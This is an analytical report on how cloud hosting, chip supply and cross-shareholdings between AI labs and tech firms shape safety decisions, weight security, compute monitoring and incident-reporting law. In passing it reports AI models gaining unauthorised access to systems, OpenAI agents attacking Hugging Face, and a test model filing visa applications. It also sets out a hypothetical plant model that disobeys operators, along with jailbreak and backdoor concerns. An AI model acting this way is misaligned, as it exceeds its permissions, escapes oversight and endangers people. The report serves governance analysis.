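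OpenAI's directors heard about the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it. This was one of several incidents that made some directors doubt that he was giving them full information.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It told Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and only cloud provider, minutes before the public announcement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, first said the partnership would continue. Three days after the dismissal, he announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter in which they threatened to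 follow them and said Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

Within five days of his dismissal from OpenAI, Altman was set to return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Microsoft received an observer seat.

Microsoft had leverage because it could continue the work without OpenAI. It had rights to OpenAI's technology, enough chips, and the money to hire OpenAI's staff. Employees could therefore threaten to leave without risking their careers, so the board faced the prospect of governing a company with no staff. Microsoft didn't have to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing, and there is no public evidence that it did.

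The employees might have forced Altman's return without Microsoft's help. Many were loyal to him, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors never gave the staff a detailed reason for the dismissal, and other companies were also offering them jobs. But few companies could have hired the whole workforce and given it comparable chips within weeks, so Microsoft's offer probably made the employees' threat to leave more credible and Altman's return faster.

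It is also uncertain whether Altman's dismissal was a safety decision. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible if the board lost trust partly because it could not check what he told it about safety. Either way, the board had the power to overrule management on safety, but it could not enforce its most important decision.

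### Partners that accepted a restriction or stayed out

Partners sometimes go along with a decision that delays their own revenue. In April 2026 Anthropic judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon and Microsoft were among the twelve launch partners of this programme, Project Glasswing. Both could have earned money by selling Mythos widely. But they gained early use of a powerful security tool that most of their competitors lacked, so they gave up less than it might seem.

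Cloud companies also help check the models they supply to the government. The California court found that outside cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing. This finding helped Anthropic in the lawsuit because the department had claimed that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors but could not explain why the tests would miss them.

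Musk has said that SpaceX could reclaim its computers from an AI that harms humanity, and the company has had two occasions to consider doing so. In June 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced the lease, the government called Fable a national security threat. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. SpaceX is not known to have restricted Anthropic's computing after either event, and by October the two companies had agreed to a much larger lease.

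Musk may have thought that neither event met his standard. SpaceX may also not have wanted to give up its largest customer just after selling shares to the public. Under the terms in force in June, SpaceX could not have given notice until about August in any case. The statement has had no visible effect so far, but a far more serious incident might lead to a different response.

### What the cases can support

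The table includes the two examples in which a partner accepted a restriction or took no action.

| Case and safety decision | Tie | What the partner did | How it is known | Outcome | Best explanation without leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India test, 2022: review of a model before release | Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and only cloud host | Tested an early GPT-4 without the joint board's approval | A former employee's claim, which Microsoft denied and then confirmed | No known penalty | A product team treated a small trial as routine |
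| Altman's dismissal, 2023: the board's power over management | The same | Offered jobs to Altman and the staff | Public statements and the employees' letter | Altman returned and three directors left | Loyalty, a pending share sale and a board that did not explain itself |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026: limits on weapons and surveillance | Amazon, Google and Microsoft host and sell Claude; Nvidia supplies chips | The cloud companies kept selling Claude for other work; Microsoft backed Anthropic in court | Company statements and court records | Anthropic kept its limits; the courts are split | The companies protected their own sales |
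| Mythos, April 2026: holding back a dangerous model | Amazon and Microsoft host and sell Claude | Joined the restricted programme | Press reports and Anthropic's announcements | The model stayed off general sale | They gained early use of a security tool |
| Fable 5, June 2026: safeguards on a released model | Amazon is an investor, host and seller | Told Anthropic and then the government about a jailbreak | Mostly unnamed sources; Anthropic confirmed that Amazon wrote a report | Models offline for nineteen days, then a stricter filter | Concern about cyberattacks, or a government request |
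| Security incidents, summer 2026: whether to keep hosting Claude | SpaceX leases data centres to Anthropic | Apparently nothing, then enlarged the lease | Inferred from both companies' filings | Service continued | Musk did not consider the harm serious enough |

No public evidence shows that a host threatened to cut off a lab's computing to change a safety decision in any of these six cases. That is mildly reassuring, but six cases are very few. If hosts made such threats in almost 40 percent of all disputes, even a random sample of six disputes would have a one-in-twenty chance of including none.

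These disputes became public because a model disappeared, a chief executive lost his job or somebody sued, so they are also not a random sample. If a host quietly asked for an earlier release and got it, there would be no such public dispute. The missing cases therefore likely include those where partners' leverage was most effective.

A single case can still show that something is possible. Microsoft tested a model without the approval of a safety board it had helped create, so a joint board does not reliably bind a partner that already has the model. The events of November 2023 show that a partner can weaken a lab's board by offering the lab's staff jobs. In both cases Microsoft could act because of what it already had, and a forecast that considered only threats to withdraw compute would have missed them.

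The Anthropic cases are more recent, but they may not predict how the same partners would act in a dispute that cost them money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could support Anthropic against the Pentagon while still selling Claude to nearly all their customers. A harder test would be a long delay to a model that a cloud company had already promised its customers, and no such dispute is on the public record.

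## What a host can see and control when it runs a rival's model

Unlike Microsoft with GPT-4, a host that only rents out computers has no licence to use its tenant's model, but the model weights are still stored on its machines. What its staff can do with the weights depends on how the two companies divide the work of running the site.

| Layer | What the host can normally see or do | If one tenant leases the whole site | What encryption hides from the host |
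|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Enter the site, measure its electricity use, cut the power | The meter reading covers a single customer | Nothing |
| Machines | Repair, replace or disconnect them | The tenant may run them day to day, but the host still owns them | The contents of memory, if the chips have special protections |
| Stored model weights | Hold copies on its disks | The tenant can manage the storage itself | The weights, if only the tenant has the key |
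| Network traffic | See how much data moves, when and where | The host usually still supplies the connection | The content, but not the amount or timing |
| Usage records | See which chips a customer has and how busy they are | The host may have fewer software records, but it can still measure power | Very little |

In an ordinary cloud service, the host's software runs underneath the tenant's and assigns it machines and storage. In a bare-metal arrangement, the tenant leases whole machines and installs its own software directly on them, so less of the host's software can read the tenant's data. But the host's staff may still be able to reach the machines, and they know that every machine in the building is leased to the same customer.

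SpaceX and Anthropic have not published how they divide the work of running the leased machines. Anyone assessing such a lease would need to know who may enter the data halls, who repairs the machines and who holds the encryption keys.

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage or in transit between sites. But chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so the hard part is protecting them in the memory of a machine in the host's building.

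### Whether a host counts as an attacker

Frontier labs' safety policies describe which attackers their security should withstand. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

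A host's executives could belong to either group. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that they belong with the espionage teams. He pointed out that Claude runs in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then probably extract the weights. That would mean Anthropic was not meeting its commitment to protect Claude from espionage teams. Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised more security than it had, but he did not call the security itself reckless.

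Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same standard, without exception, in its cloud environments as everywhere else. Clinton later told Habryka that the concern was resolved because the policy did not cover sophisticated insiders. Another Anthropic employee also wrote that the scenario was outside the policy, and doubted that hosts had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve it.

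They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers would expect 50 to 100. The employee was thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights, most of them at Anthropic. According to Habryka's discussion thread, the employee also guessed that others who could log in to the same machines would find the weights difficult to take.

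Habryka has the better argument about the wording. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic justified the exclusion partly by saying that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not much affect the risk. Few readers would take "employees" to include another company's executives.

Anthropic's view of the likelihood of theft seems more plausible, at least for now. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6 percent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A host caught stealing weights could face prosecution and lose customers who trust it with their own data. Amazon and Google would also harm a company they partly own. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, but it would risk losing its largest customer.

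The ambiguity remains even though Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as before, but it does not list the attackers in the same way or say whether a host's staff are insiders. Anthropic published a separate report on its models' risks in August. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still includes corporate espionage among the threats it defends against and still leaves out sophisticated insiders.

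Anthropic also warned in August that its weights were becoming harder to protect as it added computing capacity from providers whose security varied. It listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how much data can leave its systems, but redacted its caveats about six of them. How well such controls restrain a host depends on which company operates the equipment that enforces them.

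In October, Anthropic (2026) added the physical security of data centres to its security goals for July 2027, because it was building its own sites and using more bare-metal machines. It aims to complete a strong majority of the listed improvements, so it could meet the overall goal without finishing the physical security work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has to review major contracts for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy. That review would be a good time to decide whether a new host counts as a possible attacker.

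Anthropic recommends that labs protect the weights of future models that could automate AI research, even against the most capable governments. It makes an exception for companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime, which "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This is reasonable if the concern is catastrophe, since a rival under the same rules would have to handle a stolen copy safely. But the rival could still profit from the copy, so a tenant would have commercial reasons to keep protecting its weights from its host.

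### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses features built into a chip to stop a machine's owner from reading what runs on it. For a lab that rents machines, it works roughly as follows:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory, which the host's software cannot read.
2. As the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
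3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key from its manufacturer and sends it to the lab. This step is called attestation.
4. The lab checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software it approved.
5. If both checks succeed, the lab sends the key that unlocks the weights, and the chip decrypts them inside the protected area.

The lab then has good evidence that a genuine chip is running the approved software with its protections switched on. The lab does not learn whether that software has flaws or who has physical access to the machine. Confidential computing makes it harder for the host to copy a model, but it does not reduce the host's leverage, because the host can still switch the machine off.

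The main weakness of processor protections is physical access, which a host has. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers used inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections on Intel and AMD processors. Both manufacturers consider such attacks outside the scope of these protections.

The lab must also trust the chip's designer. Nvidia would vouch for the chips that SpaceX leases to Anthropic, but Amazon and Google would often vouch for chips they designed themselves. Confidential computing therefore offers less protection against Amazon and Google than it would against SpaceX.

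No frontier lab is known to use confidential computing to protect all its weights on other companies' machines. Google and Nvidia announced in April 2025 that Gemini would run with confidential computing on servers in customers' own buildings, so the technique can work with a leading model. Anthropic has published a paper on what running models confidentially would require, but Habryka noted in November 2025 that most of the paper's measures were not yet standard in data centres.

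In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype research environment with extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could detect that someone had altered or replaced Claude on a host's machines, but not that someone had copied it.

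### Using hosts to check on labs

A host's access could also help a regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies providing AI computing should secure the models on their machines, record how much computing customers use, verify customers' identities and the kind of work they do, and cut off those who break the rules. It focuses on the few customers with enough computing to build frontier models.

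Hosts already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. The computing in a training run is roughly:

Chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A host knows how many chips it has leased and how fast they are, and it can estimate how hard they are working from their electricity use. In June 2026, SpaceX's lease to Anthropic covered about 325,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that, together they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine days. At 20 percent, they would take about eighteen days. In 2023, the US government set 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold at which it wanted labs to report a training run. A host could therefore detect a run of this size within weeks, even with a rough estimate of how hard the chips are working.

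A host has a harder time telling whether the chips are training a model or running it for customers, which is called inference. A steady load over several weeks suggests training, since inference varies with demand. Heim and colleagues thought hosts could probably learn to distinguish the two, but warned that companies renting the chips might disguise their work. Some newer training methods also include a lot of inference, because the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Without access to the lab's code and data, a host cannot find out what data the lab used or whether it ran a particular safety test.

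Hosts' records could help verify a promised slowdown in AI training. If Anthropic agreed not to start a training run above a certain size for six months, each host could report whether its chips appeared to be running one. Someone would have to combine the reports, because Anthropic could train at one host while serving customers from another.

SpaceX might see little of Anthropic's largest training runs from Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, partly because of its ageing network and mixture of chips. Those problems would make Colossus 1 less suitable for a training run spread across several sites. A report that no large training run was happening there would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic had paused training everywhere.

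Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This check would work for a promise to leave chips idle, but a pausing lab would probably want to use them to serve customers.

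Google could help verify a slowdown at Anthropic because it hosts Anthropic's models, but labs that own their data centres, as Google does, have no outside host to check them. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to also cover companies that supply compute to their own labs. Since such a company would be reporting on itself, a regulator would need to inspect its sites or find another source of evidence.

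### What became of the customer-identity checks

The US government began to adopt one part of this approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. A January 2021 order still provides a basis for the identity checks, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

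The rule would not have covered SpaceX's lease even if it had been finished, because Anthropic is an American customer. Heim and colleagues had recommended extending its checks to domestic customers that use enough computing to train frontier models. American states have since put legal duties mainly on developers, so hosts' records remain largely unused as evidence.

### When the checker is a competitor

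Heim and colleagues expected their proposal to have little effect on competition because it would cover only the largest computing providers and customers. But many of those companies are competing to build frontier models. A rival host could use the records to work out when its tenant was training a new model and roughly how large it was. The host may already have the raw data, but a duty to analyse it would give its staff a reason to look more closely.

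A competing host also has conflicting motives about reporting problems. SpaceX could help its own model, Grok, by accusing Anthropic of breaking a slowdown. But it might stay silent if an accusation could cost it Anthropic's rent. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 suggests that officials may give a host's report a lot of weight before outsiders can examine it.

A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every host to send an independent auditor the same measurements at fixed intervals, for its own lab as well as its tenants. The host would have to keep its tenants' measurements from the staff who develop its own models. The auditor could compare the host's figures with each tenant's records. This would make it harder for a tenant to hide a training run without the host's help, and a host would have to falsify its measurements to support a false accusation.

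Letting a host cut off a rival lab is more dangerous than requiring it to keep records. An auditor can correct a mistaken report, but a lab may never win back the customers it loses during a wrongful shutdown. The regulator should therefore normally decide whether to shut off a lab's access and have the host carry out the decision. In an emergency, the host might have to act first. It should then have to justify the shutdown to the regulator within days, and it should not use the freed chips for its own models in the meantime.

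## Which company answers to regulators

American state laws and the European Union's AI Act put nearly all their duties for frontier models on the company that trained the model. A company that hosts another company's model, or sells it through its cloud, usually has no duty to tell anyone if it notices something wrong with the model.

### One failure involving three companies

Suppose a chemical company uses Claude to manage equipment at its plants in New York and Germany. It buys the model through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic runs the model on computers it leases from SpaceX. In January 2027 the model stops obeying its operators and raises the pressure in several tanks, which leak and injure workers. The case is hypothetical, but Anthropic does have these ties with Microsoft and SpaceX.

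The table compares three of the laws that could apply. The California terms come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation. The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Law | Company covered | Threshold | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
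| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The provider, which develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

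Anthropic would have to report the leak under all three laws. If the model still threatened lives, Anthropic would have 24 hours to tell a suitable American authority, such as the police. It would then report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, to California's Office of Emergency Services and to the European Commission's AI Office.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

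If the tanks had leaked without injuring anyone, Anthropic might have had nothing to report to California or New York. Both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A model that escapes its developer's control normally qualifies only if somebody dies or gets hurt, and damage to property alone has to exceed $1 billion to qualify. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

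The same definition covers stolen model weights. If a thief copied Claude from SpaceX's data centre, neither state would require a report unless the theft led to injury or catastrophic damage. The EU's code of practice is stricter and requires companies that have signed it to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

The fines also differ greatly. A first fine in either state would hardly matter to Anthropic, whose rent to SpaceX at full delivery comes to $1 million about every fourteen minutes. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine of 3 percent of that would be roughly $1 billion.

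### What the laws ask of the host and the reseller

SpaceX trains its own Grok models and presumably has to report serious incidents involving them. But both state laws limit this duty to a developer's own models, so SpaceX would not have to report incidents involving Claude on its machines. It could still do so voluntarily, because both states accept reports from any member of the public, though its unpublished contract with Anthropic might forbid this.

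New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when Anthropic decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Microsoft would probably hear the customer's first complaint, and SpaceX might hold the best record of what the machines were doing. If neither told Anthropic, the 72 hours would not start. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring both partners to report signs of trouble within hours and to preserve their records.

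Anthropic also has to answer for the security of equipment it doesn't own. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". The EU law requires adequate security for both a model and its physical infrastructure. Weak security at SpaceX's data centre could therefore put Anthropic in breach, but Anthropic can make SpaceX fix it only if their contract gives Anthropic that right.

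The reseller's position is less clear. Under the state laws, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, as a cloud company does when it sells Claude. A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. Read literally, these rules could require Google, which is both a frontier developer and a reseller, to publish its own report on each new Claude model. The legislatures probably did not intend that, since much of the report summarises assessments made under the developer's own framework.

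New York's registration rules raise a similar doubt. Only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, but the penalty clause refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large model without one. A regulator could try to apply that clause to a host, but it seems more likely that the clause doesn't apply, because a host has no statement to file.

The disclosure statement will reveal little about cross-holdings. A private developer must name every owner of at least 5 percent, but a publicly traded one must name only owners of at least 50 percent. Anthropic sold shares to the public about six weeks before the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect, so it does not have to name Amazon, despite Amazon's large stake. OpenAI is still private and would have to name Microsoft.

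Hosts and resellers have some duties in Europe. A reseller that changes a model substantially can become its provider, and the Commission's guidelines suggest counting a change as substantial if it used more than a third of the original training compute. The NIS2 Directive, a separate EU security law, requires cloud companies operating in the EU to give a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident affecting their own services. This rule would cover a break-in at Microsoft's cloud, but probably not a Claude agent that damaged a customer's plant while the cloud worked normally.

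The two state laws leave several jobs in the chemical leak to nobody:

- Neither the host nor the reseller has to tell the developer what it has seen.
- The host does not have to keep its machine records for investigators.
- The developer does not have to warn the other clouds that sell the same model.
- No company has to switch the model off. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but the state laws rely mainly on fines.

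Outsiders would also have trouble checking Anthropic's account. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. They will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, so SpaceX might never learn that Anthropic had blamed its machines.

The New York law expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another company was responsible for the harm. The injured workers could not sue under that law but would keep their ordinary legal rights. A court would then have to divide the blame among the three companies, and their contracts would be important evidence. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the liability of developers and deployers is hard to assess without concrete rules. Plaintiffs are already suing under older laws. A class action over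 OpenAI's part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relies on a California computer-fraud statute.

### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It suggests that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

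Each company promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes from the text:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
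3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

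Two of the three big cloud providers that sell Claude are not part of the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. In the chemical case, SpaceX and Anthropic would have made the accord's promises, but Microsoft would not have.

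The task force also wants to hear about incidents that the states' definitions miss. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the accompanying order to report and fix such behaviour a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies. One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic is still in court with Michael's department over the company's supply-chain designation, so it may hesitate to tell the department about problems that no law requires it to report.

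### Whether the auditors will see the contracts

Under the accord, auditors are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". It defines those controls by what a company's own models do, and its passages on the controls and the auditor do not mention suppliers, shareholders or contracts. An auditor could find that Anthropic's monitoring works well without checking whether SpaceX can suspend the machines it runs on.

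A diligent auditor could still examine some contract terms. If Anthropic's monitoring relies on records that a host keeps, the auditor needs to know whether Anthropic has a right to those records and how long the host keeps them. It would also make sense to ask who can turn off the monitoring. But SpaceX promised an audit of its own models, which doesn't obviously cover its leasing of a building to Anthropic. Anthropic's auditor would need SpaceX's permission to inspect the site, so the lease should grant it.

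Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could choose a narrow scope for the audit, or hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are plain from the accord's wording.

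An auditor that works for both SpaceX and Anthropic would earn fees from both sides of the lease, which could discourage it from blaming either company. But it could also compare the two companies' records, which separate auditors might never do. Disclosing the overlap to both board committees seems better than forbidding it, provided neither company can dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

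The signatories are poorly placed to vouch for one another. Of the fifteen possible pairs among the six companies, at least seven have a documented or reported business tie. Google is in four of those seven, as a supplier, customer or shareholder.

A supplier can still give useful evidence, such as its record of when a tenant's machines were running. Its opinion deserves more weight when it goes against the supplier's own interest, as Amazon's warning about Fable 5 did by putting Amazon's investment at risk. If SpaceX assured the government that its largest customer was safe, that opinion would deserve much less weight.

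### How the ties affect oversight

Companies that profit from each other's growth have a common reason to want light regulation. The accord's origins offer some evidence of this. Stan reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips across the industry, helped gather support. The one-page accord contains no penalties. Duball reports that Huang told reporters developers were "moving together as one". But competitors in most industries lobby together without compute or investment deals between them, so the accord might have looked much the same without such deals.

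The evidence on divided responsibility is better because it comes from the laws themselves. Only the developer has a duty to report, but each additional company between the developer and the customer can hold facts that the developer lacks. The problem also exists outside the statutes. For example, Anthropic could not have vouched for the tests that cloud providers and the military ran on Claude without its involvement.

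A regulator might also hesitate to punish a company on which several others depend. A long ban on Claude would hurt SpaceX and Amazon as well as Anthropic, though state fines are too small to hurt these partners. So far the record mostly contradicts this worry, since Anthropic's powerful partners did not prevent the Fable 5 order or the Pentagon's designation. Both measures ended up milder than they first appeared, but no public evidence shows that the partners' investments were the reason.

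The ties have also given the government and the public information they might not otherwise have had, such as Amazon's jailbreak report and the lease price in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic warned investors in its own prospectus that its models' growing autonomy could lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Securities law encourages such disclosure, though mostly about money, and the main cloud contracts have not been filed.

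A partner may also report a problem to protect itself. If New York lets Anthropic blame Microsoft for the chemical leak, Microsoft has a reason to keep careful records and to warn the authorities first. But fear of blame could also make Microsoft say as little as possible until its lawyers have read the contract. Amazon spoke up in June, while SpaceX is not known to have reported anything about Claude to a regulator. Neither company was required to.

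Whether the ties help or hinder oversight seems to depend on whether a partner volunteers what it knows. The law could make disclosure more common by requiring hosts and resellers to report serious incidents they detect to the developer and the state. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but its task covers which models and developers count as frontier ones, not hosts. New York's office can propose wider changes in its first annual report, due in 2028.

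## Whether shared interests make rivals more willing to slow down

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several competing labs agreed that labs should slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, an approach they called pacing. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, so its willingness depends partly on how much it would mind a rival getting ahead. Owning part of that rival, or renting compute to it, could change how much the lab would mind.

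### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked out how hostility between teams affects safety when several of them race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. This is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins.
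3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
4. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 minus its enmity. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

Enmity also runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity can include lost profits as well as dislike or distrust.

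Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and the follower's enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose perfect safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6. That would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, compared with 0.2 for letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety level to 0.5. The follower could then win only by going below 0.1, and it already gets 0.1 by losing, so it has no reason to try. In general:

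Leader's safety level = lead ÷ follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The chance of a disaster in this example is 50 percent. If the follower's enmity were 0.4, the leader could choose perfect safety and the chance would fall to zero.

More teams make a disaster more likely, because the two most capable teams tend to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

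Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about capabilities. With two completely hostile teams and the same spread of capabilities, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It averages about 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their safety the most. A company that hosts a rival's computing can estimate how much of it the rival uses for training, so hosting could increase the danger by revealing information about capabilities.

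The race model has only one race and one winner, whereas real labs release one AI model after another and can learn from each. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the race model also assumes a disaster hurts every company equally. Smaller incidents hurt some companies more than others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped training its models, but its rivals did not have to.

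*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, companies race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, even when it would hit everyone. Warnings about the catastrophe would then do little to slow them down, and changing what a company gets when it loses might be more useful.

### What a share in a rival changes

A cross-holding does this, since the owner collects part of the rival's winnings. A company that owns a share *s* of a rival has an interest in both companies' profits:

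Company's total = its own profit + *s* × the rival's profit

Suppose a hasty release would earn a company 10 and cost its rival 40. If the company owns 14 percent of the rival, it loses 5.6 on the shares and still gains 4.4 overall. It would delay the release only if it owned more than 25 percent, which is the company's gain divided by the rival's loss.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, gives the actual stakes from Anthropic's final prospectus. Here they are in the same example:

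| Owner and stake | Loss on the shares | Net gain from a hasty release |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 10 |
| Google, 13.4% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Amazon, 14.6% | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Amazon if it converted all its notes, 23.6% | 9.4 | 0.6 |

None of these stakes would stop the release. Google would hold back only if it expected the release to cost Anthropic about 7.5 times as much as Google earned from it. Even that may overstate Google's restraint, because the percentages count only existing shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation implies a larger number of shares, presumably because it includes those that employees and noteholders could still receive. Google's shares were worth about $147 billion at the offering price, or roughly 10 percent of that valuation.

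A company rarely loses several times what its rival gains. It could happen if a rushed release started a price war or caused a scandal that brought new restrictions on every lab. In an ordinary contest for customers, Anthropic loses about a dollar for each dollar that Google wins, and Google bears only 13 cents of that loss through its stake.

The stake has a somewhat larger effect in the race model, where it lowers the owner's enmity. If Google's enmity towards Anthropic were 0.8 and entirely about money, owning 13.4 percent of Anthropic would reduce it to about 0.69. If Anthropic had a lead of 0.4, it could then raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.58, which would reduce the chance of a disaster from 50 to 42 percent.

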